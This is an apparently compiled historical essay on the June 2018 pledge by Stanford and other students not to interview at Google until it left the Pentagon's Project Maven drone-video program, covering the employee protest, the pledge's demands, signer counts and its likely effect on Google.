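# The 2018 Student Pledge Not to Interview at Google over Project Maven

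## Project Maven and the protest at Google before the students acted

In early June 2018, students at Stanford and other universities published a pledge not to interview for jobs at Google until the company left Project Maven and gave up military technology. Project Maven is a Pentagon program, begun in April 2017, that uses machine learning (software that learns to recognize things from labeled examples) to pick out objects in drone video. Google had joined it as a subcontractor without announcing it. By the time the students acted, Google employees had spent three months trying to get the company out, with support from academics and workers at other technology companies. Google had also just told its staff that it would let the contract lapse.

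### What Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven with a memo dated 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). The new team's first, narrow task was to automate part of the work of analysts who watched drone footage for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software was to detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

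Gregory Allen (2017), an adjunct fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Most of the data was lost without anyone having looked at it. To train software for the job, people first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand. The first algorithms reached analysts on live missions in early December 2017, just over six months into the project, while most defense programs take years. Allen put the price at about $70 million.

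Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, described its aims at a technology conference in the summer of 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers together would increase "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Both remarks were on the Pentagon's website months before most of Google's staff had heard of Maven, and much of the later dispute was over which one better described the work.

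### Google's contract and what it was worth

Cukor thought the military could build such a system only with commercial partners. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, gave a similar account in OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), saying that the department had more video than its analysts could process and turned to industry for a solution. The Intercept reported that Google won its part of the work in September 2017, on an 18-month contract. Google contracted through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia, rather than directly with the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) said this arrangement hid the relationship from the public.

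Emails from September 2017, which appeared the following May in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), show that Google's sales staff understood the advantage. Aileen Black, of the defense sales team, told colleagues that the terms with ECS ruled out press releases without mutual consent and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval. Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media" and feared stories about Google secretly building AI weapons, and the company made no announcement.

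The size of the deal also became a grievance. The Intercept, citing the New York Times, reported that Diane Greene, chief executive of Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting after the disclosure that the contract was for "only" $9 million. In Black's September summary, the total was $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months, with spending "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept took the last figure as the yearly revenue Google expected, but Black's wording could also refer to everything the Pentagon meant to spend on the program, in which case Google's share would have been smaller.

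On either reading, the $9 million does little to explain why Google wanted the work. The company's cloud unit was trying to win government business from Amazon and Microsoft, as BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* reported in March 2018. Black told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which Black called "priceless". According to a source in a Reuters report, carried in Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), company officials had told employees they saw the deal as a gateway to more lucrative government work.

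### The case for the work and the case against it

Google's public defense hardly changed from March to May. The company said it was providing access to TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, for a pilot project on unclassified data. The software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only", which according to SiliconANGLE (2018) meant that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. In April a spokesperson added that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people very tedious work. The open-source argument had some merit, since the military could have kept using TensorFlow whether or not Google took its money.

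Work wrote that the Defense Department needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries". Allen, who favored the program, explained that outside experts had advised the department to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional errors would do little harm, and that counting objects in video met both conditions. Some researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack) could accept such work. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Hsu in *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* that reconnaissance, logistics and missile defense could be ethical uses of military AI.

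The term "non-offensive" described the software but not how its results were used, since analysts' findings go to people who decide on strikes. The Intercept reported in March that Google's work was meant to help analysts "better target bombing strikes" against ISIS, and that analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes, according to the Pentagon's own announcement. Allen conceded the point in his otherwise admiring article. He wrote that the stakes are low when software counts cars, but that the same footage can help to establish that a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked.

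Google's role went beyond providing free software. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would test the product from June 2018. Google engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" than detecting and classifying objects. Other emails, summarized in Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google-Earth-like AI surveillance tool*, showed that the company had proposed a system covering a whole city in near real time, in which a user could click on a building and see everything associated with it.

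Employees objected for different reasons. Some thought that humans should do work with potentially lethal results, while others wanted no military contracts of any kind. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, quit over the project. She told Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, that it felt like a betrayal to be "building several steps toward killer drones" at a company that claimed to organize information. Kowitt also found that managers' talk of supporting "our" military was not always well received by Google's international workforce.

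### The protest from March to May 2018

A few senior engineers had raised concerns with management before most of the company knew about Maven. In late February 2018 an employee posted about the project on Google's internal social platform without permission, and the news spread. Conger and Cameron made it public on 6 March. Their article, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reported that some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions that the company ought to discuss. Google told the reporters that it was working on "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning.

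Management tried to discuss the matter with employees. At a companywide meeting in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could let executives know that this was not okay. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice. Three town halls on the ethics of AI followed. The protest organizers made sure that someone asked about Maven every week, handed out stickers, and kept a tally of the people who quit.

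They also wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter became public in early April, and more than 3,100 employees had signed it by 4 April, according to The Washington Times (2018), which quoted it at length. The signers argued that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". They rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, arguing that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

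Google employees had therefore predicted that Maven would drive away recruits two months before any student signed a pledge. The prediction is limited as evidence because they made it in the course of an argument and offered no figures on applicants or refused offers. But they had told Pichai, and the public after the leak, that they thought the company was vulnerable in recruiting.

Reported signature totals differ mainly because the number kept rising and reporters took it on different days. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000 on 16 May. Reuters reported more than 4,600 on 1 June. Another version of the Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*,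 gives 6,400, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped. A year later, Kowitt put the final total at nearly 5,000. Google and its parent company Alphabet together had more than 100,000 employees by then, so the signers were a small minority, though a very large group for a protest against a single contract.

In April the campaign reached other companies when the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, started a petition asking Google to break its contract and Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stay out of military work. All four were expected to bid for JEDI, according to Gizmodo's *Tech Workers Ask Google, Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon to Not Pursue Pentagon Contracts*. The petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, reached ten signatures on 19 April and 100 on 20 April. Signing then slowed sharply, and the petition closed on 1 June with 332 signatures,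 a fraction of the number gathered inside Google.

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) confirms the date, and Reuters counted at least 13 resignations by 1 June. Gizmodo called them the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Those who left complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen, and that an ethics policy managers had promised within weeks had still not appeared. One could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google", and wondered why anyone who felt that way would stay. This was a more concrete form of the worry about recruitment in the employee letter.

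The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, published the academics' letter at the same time. Its writers included Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and the former Google employee Lilly Irani. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* asked Google to end the Maven contract, to commit not to develop military technology or let the military use the personal data it held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter went further than most of the staff in saying where Maven might lead. It predicted that once commanders trusted software to recognize objects, they would be tempted to cut back human review, and added that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. Hsu noted that Maven's goals had no direct tie to autonomous weapons, but Russell agreed that combining the same recognition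 technology with a guided missile could produce one.

More than 90 academics had signed the letter when it appeared, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Intercept reported more than 700 signatories by 1 June, and ICRAC's own list had 1,179 on 25 June. That list includes several Stanford computer scientists, among them Terry Winograd, who had been Google cofounder Larry Page's graduate adviser.

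In mid-May, Gizmodo judged that the protests had done little to move Google, which was still defending Maven and looked like a leading contender for JEDI. More than 700 employees had joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, where they discussed further ways to protest. Some staff were also planning a public rally in San Francisco in July, to coincide with a Google conference.

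## Who organized the pledge, what it demanded and how many signed

The Stanford Solidarity Network (SSN), a social justice group of graduate and undergraduate students, organized the student pledge and posted it on the petition site of MoveOn, a progressive American advocacy group. The Stanford Daily's *Amid drone program controversy, students boycott Google internships* (2018) reported the pledge on 5 June, four days after Google told its staff it would not renew the Maven contract. In the petition, the students called that decision "a huge win for those who took a stand" and added that they needed "much more".

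### How the pledge began

Niloufar Salehi, then a PhD student in computer science at Stanford and one of the first to sign, described how the pledge began in Gizmodo's *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google*. A Google recruiter had sent her a few emails while Google employees were protesting. She wanted to raise her concerns about Maven but doubted that telling a recruiter would have much effect. When she talked to other students, refusing together seemed much more promising, especially since the skills Google wanted were in high demand.

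The reasoning behind the pledge resembles that behind a strike. If one candidate ignores a recruiter's email, the company may assume that the person has another offer or no interest in the job, but it can hardly misunderstand a public list of people who all give the same reason for refusing to interview. Whether the company minds depends on how many of the signers it wanted to hire and how easily it can find others.

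Salehi also said that the students wanted to support the thousands of employees who had signed the letter to Pichai and the dozen who had resigned. Withholding their labor, she said, "seemed like a good way to show that support in practice". Students gave up much less by turning down an interview than employees did by quitting, but many more people could turn down an interview. The pledge could serve this second aim even if Google kept its policy, as long as workers in the industry heard of it. Some soon did, as the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 3* (2018), a newsletter dated 8 June, included the story in its list of press coverage.

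### The four promises

The students addressed MoveOn's *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google* to Pichai. Its opening promise, "First, do no harm", is a maxim from medical ethics that commits signers to nothing specific.

Signers then promised to refuse to take part in "developing technologies of war". This promise has no conditions or end date and does not mention Google, so it would cover work at a defense contractor or in a university laboratory as well as at a technology company. Taken literally, it would have barred signers from a project that The Stanford Daily had reported on earlier that year, which used computer vision to identify potential targets for drone strikes. The project was for Hacking for Defense, a Stanford class in which student engineers work with sponsors from the defense industry.

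The refusal to interview at Google was conditional. It applied to internships as well as permanent jobs, in The Stanford Daily's reading, and it would last until Google had done three things:

- fully withdrawn from its Maven contract;
- fully committed not to develop military technologies in the future;
- committed not to allow the use of the personal data it had collected for military operations.

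The students set no deadline and did not say who would decide whether Google had complied, so each signer would have had to judge when the promise had lapsed. This hardly mattered for the Maven contract, since it would be fairly clear whether Google had left it. But "military technologies" was a much vaguer term. Google had described even its Maven work as non-offensive, and people could reasonably disagree about whether general cloud storage for the Pentagon, such as the JEDI contract, was a military technology.

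In the last promise, signers said they would not take a job at any technology company that had not renounced turning its products into weapons for the military. They would instead "push our companies" to have no part in autonomous weapons and to support a worldwide ban on them. The phrase "our companies" suggests the organizers expected signers to work in the industry and campaign from the inside, as Google's employees were doing.

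This promise reached much further than the one about Google, though it ruled out working for a company, not interviewing with it. A signer could have interviewed at Microsoft and asked about its military contracts without breaking the pledge, but taking a job there would have been harder to justify. The students named Microsoft alongside Google as a company that weaponized technology, and Amazon and IBM were also likely bidders for JEDI. Because the text does not explain what a company must do to "reject the weaponizing" of its technology, the pledge could be read as ruling out several of the largest employers in the signers' field or as requiring them to give up very little.

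Google could have ended the refusal to interview by meeting the three conditions, which did not include supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. A signer who then went to work there would still have been bound by their other promise to press for such a ban.

Press coverage did not always make the difference clear. Gizmodo led with the refusal to interview and gave the promise about other companies one sentence, so its readers would have thought of the pledge as a boycott of one company. *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, an October 2018 opinion post in Scientific American, quoted the other three promises but left out the one about Google, which would have made the pledge look like a general refusal to do military work.

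### What the students borrowed and what they changed

The students took much of the petition from earlier protests and credited most of what they borrowed. They quoted the employee letter's statement that Google "should not be in the business of war", and they took their description of Maven from the academics' letter. According to that description, special operations forces in the Middle East had tested the software on video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The military planned to extend it to the larger Predator and Reaper drones and eventually to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that can watch a whole town. The academics also linked Maven to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because of patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done.

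The students took their three conditions for interviewing at Google almost word for word from requests in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. They turned the academics' remaining request, about autonomous weapons, into a demand for any employer.

The Tech Workers Coalition's petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, argued that companies holding sensitive data on users across the globe should not build offensive technology for "one country's military". The students reused the sentence but changed the phrase to "any country's military". The original wording is an objection to global companies siding with the United States, while the students' version would also rule out work for an American ally or for China.

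The students also quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Google executive and Stanford professor, who had written in the New York Times that "concern for its effect on humans" should guide each step of AI's development. They replied that a company that wanted to build humane AI could not also be in the business of technology for warfare.

The students demanded that Google withdraw fully from Maven before the contract ended, repeating a demand that Google's employees and the academics had already made. Google had by then conceded part of it by offering not to renew the contract, though work would continue until the contract expired in 2019. The Stanford Daily reported that the students went "a step further" than the employees by calling for full withdrawal instead of non-renewal. But the employee letter, printed in full in sUAS News' *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (2018), ends with two requests,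 the first of which is "Cancel this project immediately".

The students' demands about future work were stricter than the employees' in some ways and more lenient in others. The students' term "military technologies" is probably broader than the employees' "warfare technology", since it could include the logistics systems that Stuart Russell thought ethically acceptable. The students also included a condition on personal data, which the employee letter did not. But the employees had wanted a published and enforced policy that also bound Google's contractors, while the students asked only for a full commitment and did not mention contractors.

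The employees had only warned Pichai that recruiting would suffer. The pledge added a penalty, because its signers were among the people Google hoped to recruit and they refused, under their own names, to interview there.

### How the pledge spread and why some sympathizers did not sign

SSN announced the petition in a tweet and asked for help sharing it. The group tagged student unions at several other universities, including Berkeley, Harvard, Cornell and Chicago, as well as YDSA, the student wing of the Democratic Socialists of America. The Stanford Daily counted 20 people at Stanford, from undergraduates to professors, who appeared to have signed the academics' letter, and at least one of them seems to have signed the pledge as well.

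To sign, students left a comment with their name, department, school and expected year of graduation. Postdoctoral researchers and recent graduates could sign too, and student organizations could join by email. The Tech Workers Coalition had been much more careful about signers' privacy in its own petition, which showed no names until 100 people had signed, and then only first names and last initials, with no workplaces.

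Students signed with their full names, which made their refusal more convincing but also let any recruiter look up who had signed. Salehi told Gizmodo that some students supported the pledge but were not comfortable signing it because of their immigration status or nondisclosure agreements with technology companies. The immigration worry is understandable because foreign graduates who want to stay in the United States usually need an employer to sponsor a visa. Students with nondisclosure agreements had presumably already worked or interviewed in the industry, so they may have included some of the candidates Google would most have wanted. The list therefore understates support for the pledge, though Salehi did not say how many students declined to sign for these reasons.

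### How many signed

The Stanford Daily reported that the petition had 52 signatures on the evening of 5 June, with a goal of 100, and that not all of the signers were at Stanford. Gizmodo later reported "nearly one hundred". The Tech Workers Coalition listed Gizmodo's article on 8 June, so the number almost doubled within three days.

The only later figure comes from an October post in Scientific American, which referred to "more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other schools". It is weaker evidence than the two June counts because the post gives no source, places Google's non-renewal in May instead of June, and describes all the signers as engineering students, although some were in economics and information science. The total may have risen a little after the first week, or the writer may have rounded up Gizmodo's figure. No final total is on record, but about 100 people signed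 within days, and nothing suggests that the number later grew much.

The pledge was a small protest compared with those it followed. The tech workers' petition had drawn about three times as many signatures, and the employee letter at least forty times as many. Stanford alone had about 16,000 students, according to The Ringer (2019). The totals are not quite comparable because the students were promising to give something up themselves, while the other signers were asking companies to do something.

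The surviving copy of the petition shows 26 names before it breaks off in the middle of an entry. They come from ten universities:

| University | Visible signers |
|---|---|
| Stanford | 12 |
| Georgia Tech | 3 |
| Cornell | 2 |
| Northeastern | 2 |
| UC San Diego | 2 |
| MIT | 1 |
| ETH Zurich | 1 |
| UC Irvine | 1 |
| Emory | 1 |
| University of Washington (entry cut off at "University of Wa") | 1 |

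All 12 Stanford names are among the first 15, and the last 11 are from other universities. If the names are listed in the order people signed, the pledge began at Stanford and spread quickly, and Stanford's share of the full list was probably lower than the 12 in 26 visible here. Of the four universities that The Stanford Daily named from SSN's tweet, only Cornell appears among these 26 names. Personal contacts between researchers may have done more to spread the pledge than the student unions did, though the missing names could change that conclusion.

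Because roughly three-quarters of the names are missing, it is also impossible to say which universities were not represented. Johns Hopkins, for example, is not among the ten, and none of the reports from 2018 mentions signers there, so the surviving record neither confirms nor rules out that its students took part.

Of the 26, 14 listed computer science as their field, and most of the others were in related subjects such as computational science or informatics. Two were postdoctoral researchers at Stanford. Nine expected to graduate in 2018 and so might have been looking for work that year. Salehi told Gizmodo that several signers had interviewed at Google or done internships there.

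For most of the others, there is no way to tell. Signers entered their own details in a comment box, and the petition page describes no check on whether they were students and had no question about whether they had ever planned to apply to Google. Someone who wanted to become a professor, or who already disliked large companies, would give up nothing by signing, while someone with an interview the next week would give up a real opportunity. Nobody is known to have tracked which signers later turned down a recruiter or took a job at Google. Even if all of them kept the promise, a hundred people spread over at least ten universities and several graduation years would barely have affected the company's hiring. In early 2019, Google told The Ringer that it had seen no year-over-year decline in recruits from Stanford.

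## What the chronology shows about the pledge's effect on Google

The students published their pledge after Google had decided not to renew the Maven contract, and nearly two months after the company had promised rules for its AI work. They therefore cannot have caused the non-renewal, and they had only a few days in which to influence the AI Principles. The main events ran as follows:

- In the week of 9 April 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees at a town hall that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology. According to Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, who relied on the news site Defense One, Greene promised to sign no more work like Maven until the principles were ready and was sorry that Google had signed the first contract without them.
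- In mid-May, Bergen reported for Bloomberg that the protest had prompted Pichai to act and that he and his lieutenants were drafting the principles.
- On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract and expected to announce the principles the following week.
- On the evening of Tuesday 5 June, The Stanford Daily published the first dated report of the student pledge.
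- On Thursday 7 June, Google published the AI Principles.

### What the dates rule out

The students' petition on MoveOn mentions the non-renewal, so they must have finished the published text after Greene's announcement. They may have had an earlier draft, but nothing suggests that Google saw one. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (BNN Bloomberg, 2018) covered the protest and the coming principles at length on 4 June but did not mention any action by students.

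Based on the dates alone, the pledge could more easily have affected the AI Principles, which came out two days after it was first reported. But by the time of that report, Google had committed to publishing principles that week and had settled the most important restriction. Google had already said that the principles would rule out AI in weaponry, according to *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a New York Times story on Greene's announcement that ran in The Bend Bulletin. 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reported that Pichai had been working on the principles since the employee protest began, with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, taking part.

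In the first week of June, the students could at most have added pressure over details, such as how broadly to define weapons or whether to mention personal data. There is no sign in the final principles that they did. Google kept the right to do other military work, which the students most clearly wanted it to give up. The principles might have been even weaker without the pledge, but testing that would require comparing them with an earlier draft.

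### Whether Google already feared losing recruits

A defender of the pledge could argue that student pressure may have influenced Google before the pledge was published. By Niloufar Salehi's account in Gizmodo, the idea for the pledge goes back to the employee protests, so some students were probably already considering refusing interviews in May. If Google had noticed that potential recruits were having doubts, it might have dropped Maven partly to avoid losing them.

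People at Google were worried about recruitment well before June. Employees raised the concern in their April letter, and Bergen found in mid-May that members of Google's AI team feared Pentagon work would hurt recruiting and the company's relations with consumers. Kowitt reported that a few employees went on "interview strikes" during the Maven protest, refusing to interview or recruit candidates.

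There is no evidence, however, that students had caused the worry. Salehi doubted that complaining to a recruiter would help, and nobody is reported to have told Google what the students were planning. The fears on record all come from Google's staff, who could already see that engineers might avoid the company over military work because a dozen of their colleagues were leaving for that reason. The reply would be much stronger if recruiters had reported in May that candidates were turning down interviews because of Maven, but no such report is known.

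Concern about recruits may still have influenced the decision through Google's researchers. Pichai later said he had listened to the people who build AI when making it, and some of them had objected that Maven would make hiring harder. If that objection swayed him, he was responding to what his staff expected of future recruits in general, and he could have done so even if nobody at Stanford had organized anything.

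### What Greene and the employees credited

Greene gave her staff more than one explanation on 1 June. In remarks obtained by Bloomberg and published in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), she made the decision sound routine, saying "We've always said this was an 18-month contract", so it would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on".

Three people told Gizmodo that Greene had given a franker explanation. In their account, which Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced, she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. This is Gizmodo's paraphrase, but *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* (Mcgregor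 and Ng, 2018) later put the remark about the backlash in quotation marks and attributed it to a Google spokesperson.

"Backlash" could refer to almost everything that had happened since March. The employee letter is the most likely cause of the AI Principles, since it asked for a published policy and Greene promised one about a week after the letter became public. But the letter did not end Maven by itself, because Google was still defending the project six weeks later. The resignations in mid-May came closer to the decision and suggested that more employees might quit. The editor of Defense News wrote in C4ISRNET's *Clash of cultures?* that Google wanted to avoid a "mass exodus", though she cited nobody inside the company.

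The Intercept published the leaked emails about Google's hopes for Maven on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. They may have affected its timing, but one day is very little time to decide to leave a Pentagon program. The effect of press coverage is hard to separate from other influences, because reporters were mostly covering what employees did and leaked.

Google also had commercial reasons to end the dispute. Its share of Maven was tiny compared with its revenue of $110 billion the year before, and the New York Times reported that business-minded officials feared the protests would cost Google other defense contracts. Even so, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) puts the employees first, describing the company in its opening sentence as "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees".

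Google's executives preferred to credit its researchers. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, published the day the principles came out, that leading AI researchers had helped to guide them. Kowitt (2018) reports in *Google's Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries* that three weeks later Greene told a dinner audience that these researchers cared deeply about how people would use their technology. Pichai said more bluntly at a conference later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum." Both had a motive to play down the petition, since admitting that it had worked would have encouraged another.

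The organizers had the opposite motive. On 1 June they emailed signers of the employee letter, writing "We demonstrated that employees have a voice", and also claimed credit for the coming principles. Introducing his interview with one organizer in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, Tarnoff described Google as "caving to employee pressure". The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because many of Google's top AI researchers were among the employees who objected to Maven.

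None of these statements by Greene, Pichai and the organizers mentions the students. The organizers sent their 1 June email before the pledge was public, so its omission there is not evidence about the pledge's effect. The executives' omission is weak evidence because they were reluctant to credit protest of any kind. The pledge's absence from Kowitt's 2019 article is stronger evidence, because she interviewed 32 current and former employees, including leading activists who had no obvious reason to leave out an ally.

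Outside observers also credited the employees. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) said that Google had acted "in response to internal protest" and mentioned the academics' letter but not the pledge. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) gave the same explanation, after Google had dropped its promise on weapons and signed a new Pentagon agreement.

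### How the AI Principles compare with the students' demands

Google's text sets out seven objectives for AI, such as social benefit and safety, and four kinds of application the company would not pursue. The table compares this text and Greene's statements on Maven with the students' demands. Only the first three were conditions for interviewing at Google.

| Students' demand | Google's position in June 2018 | Met? |
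|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal from Maven | Finish the contract, which ran to March 2019, and seek no other | No, but the work had an end date |
| No military technology | No AI for weapons or other technology meant mainly to injure people; other military work continues | In part |
| No military use of personal data | General privacy commitments and a limit on surveillance, but no rule on military use | No |
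| Support for a ban on autonomous weapons | No AI for weapons at Google, but no position on a ban | No |

Greene rejected immediate withdrawal, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and that Google would complete its obligations consistently with the AI Principles. Google apparently believed that at least some Maven work was compatible with those principles, which the protest against Maven had produced.

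The students and Google wanted different things on military technology. Google said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more areas to work on. The employees had been unsure how much they had won. The organizers wrote in an email that Google would not pursue "similar" Defense Department contracts, while sources told The Intercept that the company had not committed to forgoing other military AI work.

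Some of Google's leaders went further as individuals than the company did. In 2018, Jeff Dean, its AI chief, and Demis Hassabis, who ran its DeepMind laboratory, pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Transformer. Their promises did not commit Google to back a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, welcomed the AI Principles but kept asking the company to support a treaty. In March, the coalition had written to the heads of Google and Alphabet about a ban for the first time, according to its *Rise of the tech workers*, so Google had heard this demand well before the students adopted it.

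Critics found the restrictions Google did make vague. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". The surveillance clause was weaker still, because it ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter, objected in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that governments dispute those norms, including those on drone surveillance. He thought that how Google applied the principles would matter more than the statement itself. Asaro gave a fuller version of his objection in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, saying that Maven's links to drone surveillance and possibly targeted killing should have led Google to reject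 it, but he conceded that this depended on interpretation.

This was a serious gap from the students' point of view, because a company that wanted more work like Maven could argue that the software was mainly for analyzing video and that no accepted norm forbade it.

### The decision not to bid for JEDI

Four months later, on 8 October 2018, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI, a much larger military contract. Bids were due that week. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said first that it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and second that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications.

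The second reason might have been enough on its own. JEDI would hold classified military data, as The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* noted. Google had provisional approval only for data at the "moderate" security level, while Firstpost reported that Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Bloomberg had called Google a long shot even before the employee protests, because it had less experience with the older systems that large agencies use. If Google expected to lose, it would have given up little by citing its principles as a reason to withdraw.

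Employees may have contributed to the certification problem too. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported in June that staff had objected to building "air gap" technology, which keeps sensitive data on physically separate systems, and that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without it. The work was not especially difficult, so Google could have found other engineers to do it. It was unclear whether the company had abandoned its plan to build the technology.

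Google came closest to meeting the students' broader demand when it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, because that contract was for general computing rather than weapons. The pledge could have influenced this decision, since it had been public since June. But Google did not mention students or recruitment in its statement, and the principles it cited were ones it had promised before the students published anything.

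## What hiring figures and later student pledges show

The student pledge came too late to end Google's work on Maven, but its signers also threatened to refuse future interviews with the company. Whether this threat could influence Google depended on how easily it could hire other people and what it would lose by agreeing to the signers' demands.

### The argument for withholding labor

The students did not set out their reasoning formally, but the pledge makes sense as a way to put pressure on Google only if something like the following holds:

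1. Google needs people with scarce skills.
2. The signers have those skills, and Google would otherwise hire some of them.
3. If they refuse together, Google loses more than the military work is worth to it.
4. Google therefore has a reason to give up the military work.

IEEE Spectrum's *Engineers Say "No Thanks" to Silicon Valley Recruiters, Citing Ethical Concerns*, published in August 2018, made much the same case. It argued that protests by technology workers had succeeded because companies competed fiercely for relatively scarce engineers, and that this competition also gave leverage to engineers outside the companies when recruiters approached them.

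Engineers were in demand in 2018, but the supply of new ones was growing quickly. Stanford awarded 86 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010 and 307 in 2020, according to The Stanford Daily's *Concerns over ethics, diversity lead some Stanford students to say no* (2021). Large technology companies still wanted these graduates enough to pay over $12,000 for a table at a Stanford career fair, but they could expect many applicants.

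Many of the signers probably had skills Google could use, but how many would otherwise have joined the company is unknown.

### A hundred signers against a year's growth

Alphabet (2019), Google's parent company, reported 80,110 employees at the end of 2017 and 98,771 at the end of 2018, an increase of 18,661, or an average of about 100 every two days. If all of the roughly 100 signers would otherwise have joined that year, they would have made up about 0.5 percent of the increase.

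The real share was probably smaller still, because the net increase leaves out everyone Alphabet hired to replace people who left. But many of the new jobs were in sales, administration and other work the students were not trained for. If only one job in ten suited them, 100 people would be about 5 percent of the suitable jobs, which a recruiting department might notice. That figure applies only if every signer would have taken a job at Google in 2018, when many were years from graduating.

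Alphabet's growth did not visibly slow after the pledge. Its headcount rose from 85,050 to 103,549 in the year to early 2019, and its chief financial officer called cloud computing a "primary area for headcount growth", IBTimes UK reported. Google's cloud division, which held the Maven contract, was therefore among the company's fastest-growing parts by headcount. These totals cannot show whether Google had to accept weaker candidates, but the company said in early 2019 that it was recruiting as many people from Stanford as before.

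The pledge looks stronger when compared with the value of the Maven contract, which was small. Google's sales staff had expected the contract to bring in $15 million over 18 months. To cost Google that much, the pledge would have had to do $150,000 of damage per signer, about the same as the $140,000 starting salary that The Stanford Daily reported for software engineers at top internet companies. The damage needed per signer would be lower if it were based on Google's profit from the contract instead of its revenue.

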